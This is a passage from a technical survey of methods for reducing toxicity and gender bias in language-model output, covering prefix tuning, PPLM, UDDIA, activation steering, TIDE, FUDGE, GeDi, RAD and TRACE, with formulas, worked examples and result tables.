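Training a prefix with all four losses lowered the small GPT-2's score on StereoSet's fill-in-the-gap examples from 62.6 to 55.7, and its CrowS-Pairs score from 56.9 to 51.5. The ordinary loss alone lowered the StereoSet score only to 61.0. Full finetuning with the same four losses gave 61.6 on StereoSet and 46.2 on CrowS-Pairs, which is below the unbiased score of 50. Perplexity rose from 30 to 47 with the prefix and to 64 with full finetuning, which can more easily overfit such a small dataset.

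Wang and Demberg count 15 million trained parameters for the prefix, or 12% of the model. Nearly all of these are in the reparameterisation network, which the developer deletes after training. The saved prefix has 10 × 12 × 768 × 2 = 184,320 numbers, or 0.15% of the model.

The new text had other problems. The model now often wrote about politics and science, as in the news articles it had trained on. In 100 sentences that Wang and Demberg checked by hand, 12 got a person's gender wrong, compared with 7 for the original GPT-2. One read "The man was well-known for her role in the campaign." The model still described women as someone's wife more often than men as someone's husband. The fairness score from human raters rose from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 5, but the raters hardly agreed with one another.

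### Why a prefix may be too weak

The attention formula shows one limit. All the weights add up to 1, so the prefix and the text compete for them. If the prefix receives a share α, the output of the layer is

(1 − α) × (output without the prefix) + α × (weighted average of the prefix's values)

If every position matches the query equally well, ten prefix positions and ten tokens of text give an α, the prefix's share of attention, of 0.5. With 990 tokens of text, α falls to 0.01. Training can raise α by producing prefix keys that match many queries, but this leaves less attention for the text.

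Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that this trade-off is why prefix tuning does badly on newer models. After training on one example per category, Llama 2 7B Chat sorted encyclopedia entries correctly 61% of the time with a prefix and 90% with a low-rank update. The figures for recognising emotions were 6% and 36%. The gaps were smaller for Qwen2.5 3B. Li and Liang's prefixes fell behind finetuning on summarisation, which also had much longer inputs than the restaurant task.

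The standard toxicity prompts are very short, so tests on them favour prefixes. A prefix could lose much of its effect in a long conversation.

The formula also shows that, within one layer, a prefix shrinks the attention weights of all the text's own tokens by the same factor, so it cannot change their relative sizes. Petrov and colleagues proposed in 2023 that this limit explains the method's weakness. Wang, Chen and colleagues disagree because the prefix changes the internal states passed to later layers. They also found large changes in attention in deep models that still performed badly.

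Their remedy removes the prefix from the average it shares with the text. Each layer instead adds a separate trained term that depends on the current token's query, so its effect varies with the context but does not shrink as the text grows. Preference training on general data with this method raised Qwen2.5 3B's win rate against other models' answers by 4.7 points, compared with 3.5 for a low-rank update. They did not test it on toxicity or bias.

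What the model already knows also limits what a prefix can do. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a language model as having learned many kinds of text and inferring from the context which kind it is continuing. A prefix acts as evidence for one of them. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. With a learned prefix of six positions, the networks predicted almost as well as possible for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. No prefix worked as well when the coin was equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, because the prefix pushed the networks towards a single bias. Retraining the weights solved this.

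Polite writing is common in training data, so a prefix should be able to select it, but text in which nurses are men as often as women is much rarer and may not be there to select. This explanation extrapolates a long way from results on coin flips. It fits Xie and Lukasiewicz's small gains, but not Wang and Demberg's finding that a prefix beat full finetuning.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* that, for a single layer with fixed weights, there are datasets that no prompt, however long, can make it reproduce. They also proved that a suitable transformer with the right prompt can approximate any reasonably smooth function, so the limits depend on the model.

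Even a strong prefix leaves the model's associations in its weights, so it doesn't protect against someone who has the weights and wants to generate toxic text.

### Results on larger models

The fairness prefix from Wang and Demberg also worked on larger models, though less reliably. Llama 2 7B's score on one StereoSet task fell from 69.1 to 61.2 with almost no loss in language modelling. On the other task, choosing a sentence to follow a given one, the language modelling score dropped from 94.7 to an average of 79.2, and the worst runs performed almost at random. Wang and Demberg reused the settings from the small GPT-2 and expect better results from longer training.

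Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, proposed that vendors send out learned prefixes as safety updates between model releases. They used prompt tuning with 50 positions, which for Llama 2 7B is about 205,000 parameters, or 0.003% of the model. Training requires a safer model to learn from, but uses only its outputs. For this they used models that Li, Yong and Bach had detoxified with DPO.

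The prefix first learns to imitate the safer model's replies. Then DPO trains it to prefer the least toxic of that model's replies over clearly more toxic ones from the original model. Imitation alone hardly reduced toxicity, much as in Qian and colleagues' experiment, and DPO alone made the text far less fluent.

| Model | Toxicity probability | With the instruction "Generate safe responses." | With the prefix | Safer model | Perplexity with the prefix |
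|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% | 8.7 → 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% | 8.0 → 14.4 |
| Aya 23 8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 9.1 → 12.6 |

On two of the three models, the prefix outperformed the model it had learned from. Selecting the least toxic replies probably explains this. The prefix was trained on prompts from the same part of RealToxicityPrompts as the test prompts, but it also worked on a separate set of attack questions, where Llama 3's toxicity probability fell from 80.8% to 17.5%. But the prefix also raised Llama 3's perplexity by 79%.

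In a separate comparison on Llama 2, the prefix lowered toxicity by 69%, the same as a rank-1 low-rank update with about twelve times as many parameters. A rank-16 update lowered it by 73%. These results suggest that prompt tuning can detoxify short continuations from base models of this size, even though it performs poorly on some other tasks. All three models are from 2023 or 2024 and are base models or close to it, so the results may not carry over to current chat models. Users of commercial models usually cannot attach a learned prefix, because the services accept only text.

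### Combining prefixes

An operator who wants less toxicity and less bias might train a prefix for each and use both. Qian and colleagues tested combined prefixes on sentiment and topic, with fairly good results. When they placed two separately trained prefixes one after the other, the text was negative in 66% of cases and on the right topic in 65%, and the order of the prefixes made no difference. Training the prefixes together raised these figures to 81% and 77%, but it also raised perplexity from 18 to 41.

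Reducing toxicity and gender bias together was harder. Arif and colleagues tried three ways of doing it on Llama 2 7B. The toxicity prefix alone gave a toxicity probability of 43% in this test but 12.5% in their main test, and they do not explain the difference. The bias measure is the share of sentences with any gendered word, so a model can do well on it by avoiding words such as "he" and "she".

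| Method | Toxicity probability | Sentences with gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 100% | 66% |
| Toxicity prefix only | 43% | 70% |
| Average of the two prefixes | 100% | 60% |
| Second prefix trained on top of the first | 83% | 15% |
| One prefix trained for toxicity, then for bias | 58% | 3% |

Averaging the two prefixes destroyed both effects. This is unsurprising because nothing in training gives the same position in each prefix the same function, and the average of two keys may match neither set of queries. In the last two methods, the bias training again included half as many toxicity examples to prevent forgetting of the first task, but some forgetting still occurred.

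With the bias prefix alone, output on the toxicity prompts became extremely repetitive, so Arif and colleagues rightly do not count the apparent elimination of toxicity as a success.

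## Classifiers that change the model's internal state

Guided decoding, the third family, intervenes while the model generates text. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which uses a small attribute classifier to change the model's internal state before each word.

A language model keeps a *cache* of the key and value of every earlier token in every layer, so that it does not have to process the earlier text again when it adds a token. PPLM changes these cached keys and values, whereas a learned prefix adds new ones. PPLM computes a new change for each token it generates.

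The classifier is a single layer that takes the average of the model's final internal states over the text so far and returns the probability that the text is toxic. For GPT-2 medium, it has about 2,000 parameters. Dathathri and colleagues trained it on labelled online comments.

### One token, step by step

Suppose the text so far is "My boss is an".

1. The model computes its usual next-word distribution, p.
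2. The program averages the vectors of all possible next words, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the result to the model as if it were the next word. The classifier then scores the text including this blend. A blend works better here than a single sampled word, because the program can trace a gradient through it.
3. The program computes how each number in the cache affects the objective below, and moves the cache a small step in the direction that improves it.
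4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, ten times per token in the toxicity experiments.
5. The model runs again with the changed cache, which gives a new distribution, p̃.
6. The program mixes p̃ with p and draws the next word.

With H for the cache and ΔH for the change to it, the objective to maximise is

ln p(non-toxic | H + ΔH) − 0.01 × KL(p̃ ‖ p)

where KL(p̃ ‖ p), the *divergence*, is the sum of p̃(word) × ln(p̃(word) / p(word)) over all words. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. For toxicity, each step has the same length (0.02 per layer) however steep the gradient is.

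The first term reduces toxicity, and the second protects fluency. Without the second term, the steps soon lead to internal states that score well with the classifier but produce nonsense. In the example, "artist", "optimist" and "idiot" start with probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. If the changed cache gives 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, the divergence is 0.11. If it instead gave a probability of 0.30 to a word that originally had one in a million, the divergence would be 3.5. The penalty for removing an insult is therefore small, about a thirtieth of the penalty for introducing an absurd word.

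The final mixture is a second safeguard. It is proportional to p̃^0.9 × p^0.1, so a word also needs some probability under the original model. Mixing leaves "idiot" at 0.013, almost as low as before, and lowers the absurd word from 0.30 to 0.10. That is still far too high, so mixing can't make up for a cache that has gone badly wrong.

Four volunteers labelled GPT-2's outputs. With trigger phrases designed to provoke racist text, the share of toxic outputs fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. With one-word prompts, it fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks".

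Changing a model's internal state can make its text less fluent without raising perplexity. When Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards positive or negative sentiment, perplexity stayed at about 42, but human fluency ratings fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. The rating rose to 3.29 when they also generated ten versions, discarded repetitive ones and kept the one with the best classifier score. They did not use this selection step in the toxicity tests.

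### Where PPLM breaks down

If the steps are too large, the text becomes repetitive. In one test, PPLM steered a text about potatoes towards science by raising the probability of words on a list. With a step size of 0.01, GPT-2 wrote a readable paragraph about potatoes and health. With 0.1, it wrote a few words and then repeated "experiment" until the end, since repeating a listed word is the easiest way to satisfy that objective. A toxicity classifier allows similar shortcuts, because gibberish isn't toxic. Smaller steps help, as does not modifying the cache after the first 20 tokens.

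The classifier also has to score unfinished sentences, although it was trained on whole comments, and PPLM looks only one token ahead. After "She assured him that he was not an", the word "idiot" would complete a kind sentence, but the classifier may well push the model away from it. An insult made of harmless words may become recognisable only at the end, when the earlier words can no longer be changed.

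PPLM is also slow. Each of the ten steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the model, whereas ordinary generation needs only one forward pass per token. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, PPLM took 22 times as long as GPT-2 alone.

### Reducing toxicity and bias together

A method that reduces toxicity can increase bias if it helps one group more than another. Suppose 60% of prompts about men and 70% of prompts about women lead to toxic text. If a method lowers these figures to 20% and 50%, toxicity falls for both groups, but the gap between them grows from 10 points to 30. A model can also be toxic and have no gap, if it produces toxic text equally often for both groups.

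Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, therefore put both aims into one objective. Their method, UDDIA, penalises each possible next word for carrying information about an attribute such as gender or toxicity:

penalty(word) = sum over values a of p(a | word) × ln [p(a | word) / target(a)]

The loss is the average penalty, weighted by the model's probability for each word. For gender, the target is one half for each gender. A word with no gender association has a penalty of 0, while a word with an 80% association with women has a penalty of 0.19. For toxicity, the target is close to zero. With a target of 1%, a word that has a 90% probability of being toxic has a penalty of 3.8. The loss falls when the model moves probability away from such words. Another term accounts for the context.

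The researchers used PPLM's loss for toxicity because it was easier to implement, and added the gender penalty to it. For gender, they compared each word's vector with directions derived from lists of gendered words, so they needed no trained classifier.

UDDIA also changes less of the model than PPLM does. It adjusts only the *bias terms*, constants that each layer adds to its results (the name has nothing to do with social bias), and leaves the cache unchanged. One gradient step per token is enough. For gender, UDDIA intervenes only when the difference between the groups exceeds a threshold, but for toxicity it intervenes at every token. It first adjusts the upper half of the layers. If the finished text's perplexity is too high, UDDIA discards the text and starts again, adjusting fewer layers, a procedure called *redo*.

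To test both aims at once, Yang and colleagues took 175 prompts with gendered words from RealToxicityPrompts and made a copy of each with the gender swapped. They compared GPT-2 Large with three versions of UDDIA:

| Version | Toxicity probability | Toxicity gap between genders | Regard gap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 71.4% | 20.6 | 0.81 | 24.6 |
| Bias only | 40.0% | 30.9 | 0.56 | 22.7 |
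| Toxicity only | 28.3% | 24.6 | 1.14 | 22.8 |
| Both | 10.0% | 15.4 | 0.24 | 22.7 |

Reducing toxicity alone widened both gaps, as expected from the argument. But the version that targeted only bias widened the toxicity gap even more, so optimising one measure of bias can worsen another. The joint version did best on every toxicity and bias measure. With only 175 pairs, the gaps could vary substantially between samples of prompts.

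On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, the joint version lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 52.0% to 6.5% and its perplexity from 25.5 to 22.8. Yang and colleagues suggest that the toxicity gradient may also make the text more natural. A simpler explanation is that the redo step rejects text with high perplexity, which directly lowers the measured perplexity. Human raters found the toxicity-only version slightly less fluent than GPT-2, at 3.77 compared with 3.86 out of 5.

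UDDIA took 0.70 seconds per token, half as long as PPLM but over twenty times as long as GPT-2 alone. Nearly all of the extra time comes from reducing toxicity. In a separate test, the version that reduces only bias was 16% slower than the unmodified model.

### Fixed directions and selected attention heads

A cheaper method computes one direction in advance and uses it for every token. The developer runs the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts, records its activations (the numbers inside it) and subtracts the toxic average from the non-toxic one. During generation, the program adds a multiple of this difference to the activations:

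z ← z + α × σ × v

Here z is the activation, v the average difference, σ a measure of how much the activations normally vary and α the strength. This method, called *activation steering*, needs no backward passes and no classifier during generation. Lee and colleagues similarly subtracted a single toxic vector from GPT-2's internal state.

Two methods of this kind show the usual trade-off. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, tested them on GPT-2 Large with 1,199 especially provocative prompts and three completions per prompt. Toxification Reversal, from 2023, lowered the share of prompts with a toxic completion from 64% to 32% and raised perplexity from 4.1 to 6.6. DeStein, from 2024, lowered the share to 6% and raised perplexity to 8.7. (All these perplexities are low because the sampling temperature was 0.1.)

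Steering every part of a model disturbs much that is unrelated to toxicity, so some methods steer only selected *attention heads*. Each layer has several of these heads working in parallel, and a typical model with 7 or 8 billion parameters has about a thousand. Researchers often train a small classifier on each head's activations and select the heads whose classifiers detect toxicity most accurately. But a head can carry information about toxicity without influencing what the model writes.

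*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability that a head's signal is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity, meaning that the text would be toxic with the signal and harmless without it. Nobody can observe both cases for the same text, so the paper fits a linear model that predicts toxicity from the head's activations and 32 numbers that summarise all the heads. These numbers are meant to account for topic and style, which affect many heads at once. The method uses this model to score each head, then steers the heads with the highest scores.

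The tests ran instruct models from 2023 and 2024 on machine-written paraphrases of ToxiGen statements. The toxicity scores come from Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and are not comparable with those from Perspective API.

| Model | Toxicity without steering | Heads chosen by accuracy | CausalDetox | Perplexity without steering | Perplexity with CausalDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.183 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
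| Vicuna 7B | 0.178 | 0.164 | 0.139 | 12.2 | 13.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.159 | 0.133 | 0.121 | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.256 | 0.173 | 0.152 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

The choice of heads helps, though the reductions are modest. Two of the researchers also rated 60 Llama 3 outputs per method without knowing which method had produced them. The share of toxic outputs fell from 24.0% to 18.4%, or by about three outputs.

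Switching heads off without any steering gives better evidence that the selected heads matter. Switching off the 36 heads with the highest CausalDetox scores lowered Llama 3's toxicity from 0.250 to 0.209 and raised perplexity to 16.1. Switching off the 36 heads chosen by accuracy lowered toxicity only to 0.239 and raised perplexity to 30.5.

The directions also transfer between datasets. A direction computed from the ToxiGen paraphrases lowered Llama 3's toxicity on human-written toxic sentences from 0.475 to 0.363, as much as a direction computed from the human-written ones did.

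Too much steering ruins the text, sometimes abruptly. On the same human-written sentences, steering 10 heads in Mistral gave a toxicity of 0.306 and a perplexity of 9.4. Steering 18 heads at the same strength lowered toxicity to 0.046 but raised perplexity to 71.8, and a judge model rated the fluency 0.30 out of 2.

A fixed direction also affects requests that carry no risk of toxicity. At the strengths used in the main tests, accuracy on school-level maths problems fell by 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points in all four models. Llama 3's accuracy, for instance, fell from 51.4% to 46.7%. Wang and colleagues also tried a direction tailored to each input, averaged from similar training examples. This lowered Llama 3's toxicity only slightly further, from 0.183 to 0.173, and raised perplexity from 13.0 to 14.8.

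Steering doubled the time per input, from 1.35 to 2.72 seconds. The paper also reports an overhead of less than 1%, which contradicts its own timings. Adding a vector to a few activations should take almost no time, so the delay may come from the software rather than the method.

### Gradient estimates from forward passes alone

Saglam and Kalogerias keep PPLM's idea of following a gradient for each input, but they estimate it without any backward passes. Their method, TIDE, changes the prompt's *embeddings*, the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input. It works on whole completions:

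1. The model completes the prompt, and Perspective API scores the completion.
2. The program makes 8 or 16 copies of the embeddings, adds different random noise to each, and has the model complete every copy. Perspective API scores these completions too.
3. From the scores, the program estimates the gradient and moves the embeddings a fixed distance in the direction that lowers toxicity.
4. It stops as soon as the new completion scores below 0.5, and otherwise repeats the procedure, up to ten times.

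With X for the embeddings, U for the noise, μ for its scale and N for the number of copies, the estimate is

gradient ≈ (1/N) × sum of [(score(X + μU) − score(X)) / μ] × U

Suppose the original completion scores 0.8 and two noisy copies score 0.6 and 0.9. With μ = 0.1, the first copy's noise gets a weight of −2 and the second's a weight of 1. Moving against the gradient shifts the embeddings towards the first copy and, half as strongly, away from the second.

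The classifier scores only complete outputs, which avoids PPLM's problem with unfinished sentences. Any classifier works, including one whose internals are secret. The changes to the embeddings are so small that the nearest tokens are still those of the original prompt.

These are the results for the same 1,199 provocative prompts, again with three completions of 20 tokens each:

| Base model | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity | Average time per prompt with TIDE |
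|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% → 6.0% | 3.5 → 5.2 | 9.0 s |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.5% → 0.3% | 4.3 → 4.2 | 2.9 s |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.8% → 0.2% | 3.4 → 4.6 | 4.5 s |
| GPT-2 Large | 63.9% → 0.3% | 4.1 → 5.5 | 4.4 s |

The toxicity figures overstate how well TIDE works, because it runs until Perspective API returns a score below 0.5, and the test counts how many completions the same API scores above 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore rescored the completions with Detoxify. TIDE still beat a method that reweights words during decoding, but the difference almost disappeared for two of the four models. For Llama 3.1, TIDE scored 0.123 and the other method 0.127.

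It is also unclear how much the gradient estimate contributes. A twelve-token prompt for Llama 3.1 is represented by 49,152 numbers, and 16 random directions explore very little of that space. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that a rough direction is good enough. But each round also gives the model another chance to produce a harmless completion. A comparison with random moves of the same length would show whether the direction matters.

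At a temperature of 1, completions vary so much that a single score is a poor measure of the embeddings, so TIDE averages the scores of eight completions for each copy, or 72 completions per round for GPT-2 Large. The share of the 1,199 prompts that led to a toxic completion in 25 tries then fell from 99.1% to zero, while perplexity rose from 7.7 to 14.0. The drop to zero is surprising because an average score below 0.5 doesn't prevent individual completions from scoring higher.

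TIDE took up to nine times as long as the competing decoding method, which took about a second per prompt. Most prompts need only one or two rounds, and the median time for Llama 3.1 was 3.3 seconds. But every round regenerates the whole completion many times, so answers of several hundred tokens would take far longer than the 20-token completions in these tests.

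## Classifiers that reweight words or reject outputs

PPLM and the methods that followed it use a classifier to change the model's internal state. It is simpler to adjust the model's output probabilities, or to generate several texts and keep the least toxic one.

### One rule for reweighting words

Bayes' rule, which showed earlier how far a control token can move a word's probability, also shows how likely each next word would be if the finished text had to be non-toxic:

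p(word | context, non-toxic) = p(word | context) × p(non-toxic | context, word) / p(non-toxic | context)

The first factor is the base model's ordinary probability. The second is the probability that the finished text will be non-toxic if this word comes next, and a classifier has to estimate it. The denominator is the same for every word, so the program can leave it out and rescale the results to add up to 1. Many methods also raise the classifier's estimate to a power w, the strength:

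new p(word) ∝ p(word | context) × p(non-toxic | context, word)^w

Here is an example for the context "You are such an":

| Next word | Old probability | Probability of non-toxic text | New probability, w = 1 | New probability, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| optimist | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| artist | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

At w = 1 the products are 0.05, 0.24 and 0.18. Dividing each by their sum, 0.47, gives the fourth column. If the classifier's estimates are right, this is exactly the distribution given by Bayes' rule. "Idiot" still has a probability of 0.11 because the classifier assigns a 10% chance that the text will turn out harmless, for instance as a joke between friends.

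A higher w removes more insults, but the weighting no longer follows Bayes' rule and also distorts the choice between harmless words. At w = 20, "artist" would have a probability of 0.88 and "optimist" 0.12, although their scores differ by only 0.1. This is one way strong guidance makes text less varied and less natural.

*Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, notes that the classifier can be a reward model, another pretrained model or an external API.

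All these forms of what *Beyond Tokens* (2026) calls classifier-guided decoding share a practical obstacle, the amount of computation they require. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the classifier would have to run 50,000 times for every word of output. The methods below differ mainly in how they avoid this.

### Classifying unfinished text

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) runs a small classifier on only the base model's 200 most likely next tokens. The classifier has to predict a property of the finished text from an unfinished one, so Yang and Klein train it on the first token of each labelled text, the first two tokens, and so on, always with the label of the full text. If a text starts politely and ends in abuse, its polite opening is still labelled toxic.

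FUDGE needs only the base model's output probabilities, and its classifier can be reused with any other model that splits text into the same tokens. Yang and Klein tested it on rhyme, topic and formality, but not on toxicity. In the topic test, human raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's, and rated FUDGE's texts slightly more fluent (4.16 compared with 4.05 out of 5). FUDGE generated 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

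*Controlled Text Generation for Large Language Model with Dynamic Attribute Graphs* (2024) tests FUDGE's effect on toxicity in five models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. With randomly chosen prompts, FUDGE lowered the average toxicity score only from 0.131 to 0.123, while perplexity rose from 27 to 53. With the most toxic prompts, toxicity fell from 0.351 to 0.286, but perplexity rose from 33 to 368, which suggests that much of the text was barely readable.

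According to the paper, the small classifier overrides the large model when toxicity is high. This could happen because only the ratios between the classifier's scores matter in the reweighting rule. After a very toxic prompt, the classifier may give almost every word a score close to zero, but a strange word with a score of 0.02 still gains twentyfold relative to a natural one with a score of 0.001.

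These figures come from the developers of a rival method, which changes fewer words. The method samples continuations from the model, scores them with a classifier, and lowers the logits of a few words typical of the toxic ones. With the most toxic prompts, this reduced toxicity to 0.231 and left perplexity at 34. On the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca, it took about 3.5 seconds per text, compared with 5.8 for FUDGE and 1.0 for the model alone.

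### Scoring the whole vocabulary in two runs

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses a small language model to score every word in the vocabulary. The small model is GPT-2 medium, finetuned on online comments, each preceded by a control token for "toxic" or "non-toxic". GeDi uses it only to guide a larger model, although it could write non-toxic text by itself.

At each step, the small model processes the text so far twice, once after each control token. This gives two probabilities for every possible next word. If the two labels are equally common, Bayes' rule turns them into a classifier:

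p(non-toxic | text) = p(text | non-toxic) / (p(text | non-toxic) + p(text | toxic))

Qian and colleagues use the same ratio to train their contrastive prefixes, but GeDi computes it during generation, for every possible next word at once. Krause and colleagues estimate that this takes about 10,000 times less computation than running an ordinary classifier on each word.

In practice, GeDi also adjusts for text length, sets the strength w above 1, and removes some of the words with the lowest classifier scores.

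Comparing the two labels also has the advantage of cancelling whatever they have in common. Krause and colleagues show this with a small model trained on positive and negative film reviews. Raters thought that 55–61% of its positive continuations of book chapters resembled film reviews when it wrote them by itself, but only 2% when it guided GPT-2 instead. A word such as "cinematic" is likely with both labels, so GeDi does not favour it.

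To reduce toxicity, Krause and colleagues guided the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and had people rate 100 texts per method. Average toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, and the rating for language quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4. Guided generation took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for GPT-2 alone and 3.1 for PPLM.

The quality result may not carry over to ordinary use. In this test, the program always picked the most likely word and penalised repetition, so it never drew an odd word by chance. With random sampling, GeDi's perplexity has been high, reaching 166 in Qian and colleagues' comparison.

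### Reusing earlier computation

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD), return to running a classifier on individual candidates, but each run takes little compute. RAD considers only the 20 or 50 most likely words. Its classifier, which they call a reward model, is a small GPT-2 finetuned on 2 million online comments that people had labeled for toxicity.

RAD caches its classifier's earlier results, so the classifier processes only the new token for each candidate. For a 20-token text with 20 candidates per step, this reduces the number of tokens processed from 4,200 to 400, not counting the prompt.

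Like FUDGE, RAD trains its classifier to predict the label of the whole text from every fragment, but errors on longer fragments count more. It also uses a slightly different rule, adding a multiple of the reward to each logit:

new logit = old logit + β × reward

The reward lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for less toxic text. Since logits are exponents, adding β × reward to each word's logit multiplies the word's probability by exp(β × reward) before rescaling.

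Deng and Raffel used 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. These are some of their results with 20 candidates per step:

| Model and method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.384 | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| with GeDi | 0.242 | 5.5% | 60.0 |
| with RAD, β = 10 | 0.265 | 7.6% | 12.5 |
| with RAD, β = 100 | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.7 |
| with RAD, β = 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 20.0 |
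| LLaMA 65B | 0.337 | 21.5% | 10.4 |
| with RAD, β = 100 | 0.232 | 8.1% | 12.3 |
| with RAD, β = 500 | 0.133 | 1.9% | 28.6 |

On GPT-2, RAD removed nearly all toxic outputs before perplexity rose much. Its fluency advantage over GeDi is probably smaller than it looks, because Deng and Raffel took GeDi's perplexity from earlier work and measured RAD's with only 20 candidates per step. Restricting the choice to likely words lowers perplexity by itself. With 50 candidates and β = 100, RAD's perplexity was 19.0.

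RAD worked less well on LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model. Deng and Raffel suspect this is because LLaMA splits text into tokens differently from the GPT-2 classifier, which distorts the scores. They recommend building the classifier from a small model in the same family as the base model.

The extra computation depends on the sizes of the two models. Deng and Raffel estimate that RAD needs 3.4 times as much computation as GPT-2 Large alone, but only 3% more than LLaMA 65B alone. For GeDi, they estimate 1.9 times as much and 1% more. These figures count arithmetic operations rather than running time. Storing separate results for each candidate also uses memory, which limits how many requests a machine can handle at once.

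Later work has further reduced the computation needed. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) trains a reward model to imitate RAD's while scoring all candidates in one run. It can express fewer patterns of scores, but it matched RAD on the toxicity and sentiment benchmarks. In 2026, Saglam and Kalogerias reran RAD on newer models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. They report that their method, TIDE, usually balanced toxicity and fluency better at low temperature.

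### Harmless words with toxic endings

A word can be harmless and still make an insult likely later. Suppose the context is "My boss is", and the candidates are "such" and "kind". Neither word is toxic. But suppose "such" leads to an insult in 60% of continuations and "kind" in 5%, and a classifier gives finished texts a non-toxic probability of 0.1 if they contain an insult and 0.9 if they don't. The correct values for the reweighting rule are averages over the possible endings:

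- "such": 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42
- "kind": 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86

If the base model gives the two words equal probability, the rule should make "kind" twice as likely as "such". A classifier that uses only the words so far would leave their probabilities equal.

This average over possible continuations can't be computed exactly for real text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different sequences for the next 20 tokens. FUDGE and RAD instead train their classifiers to estimate the average from unfinished text. This lets FUDGE favor words, to some extent, for what they are likely to lead to. When Yang and Klein used it to generate text about space, it produced the phrase "a mysterious ship", which led to a mention of Earth. But a small classifier then has to learn both what toxic text looks like and how texts usually continue.

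Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, separate these two tasks. For the second, they use a *hidden Markov model*, a simple model of text that moves between a limited number of hidden states and picks each token according to its current state alone. It writes poor text, but a program can sum over all its possible continuations exactly. TRACE has four steps:

1. **Imitate the base model.** The developers train the hidden Markov model on 10 million texts that the base model wrote. They do this once for each base model.
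2. **Fit the classifier.** Each token gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the product of all the weights in a text estimates the probability that it is non-toxic. This takes about ten seconds.
3. **Work backwards.** For each hidden state and each number of remaining tokens, the program computes the expected product of the weights still to come, and stores it.
4. **Reweight.** During generation, the program estimates which hidden states each candidate word would lead to, looks up the stored values, and applies the reweighting rule with w = 1.

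To illustrate the third step, suppose a model has two states, "calm" and "angry", with average token weights of 0.99 and 0.80. At each step, a calm text stays calm with probability 0.9, and an angry one stays angry with probability 0.7. With one token left, the expected weight is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.97 from the calm state and 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.86 from the angry one. With two tokens left, each term in these sums is multiplied by the stored one-token value for the state it leads to, which gives 0.93 and 0.77. The gap is wider when more text remains, so TRACE avoids words that signal anger well before an insult appears.

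TRACE's classifier is crude because it multiplies fixed word weights, so "idiot" counts against a text even in "he is not an idiot". Weng and colleagues confirm that neural classifiers predict toxicity more accurately, but TRACE controlled toxicity better than several methods that use them. The researchers conclude that a good estimate of how a text will continue can make up for a simple classifier.

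A hidden Markov model also captures little of the context. It predicts almost the same next words after "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one", although "season" fits only the coach. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group, addresses this with LTLA ("Learning to Look Ahead"). LTLA uses one trained layer to predict the hidden Markov model's hidden state from the base model's internal state, which contains much more information about the context. The hidden Markov model then looks ahead as before. This adds little computation because the base model has already computed its internal state.

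These are the results for GPT-2 Large on RealToxicityPrompts:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 | 1.0 |
| TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.5 | 1.1 |
| TRACE with stronger guidance | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 | – |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 1.5% | 29.8 | 1.14 |

Both methods greatly reduce toxicity while adding little time and barely changing the variety of word sequences. LTLA improves on TRACE only slightly. According to the LTLA paper's full results, the fall from 0.254 to 0.015 is in toxicity probability, although the paper's introduction calls it average toxicity.

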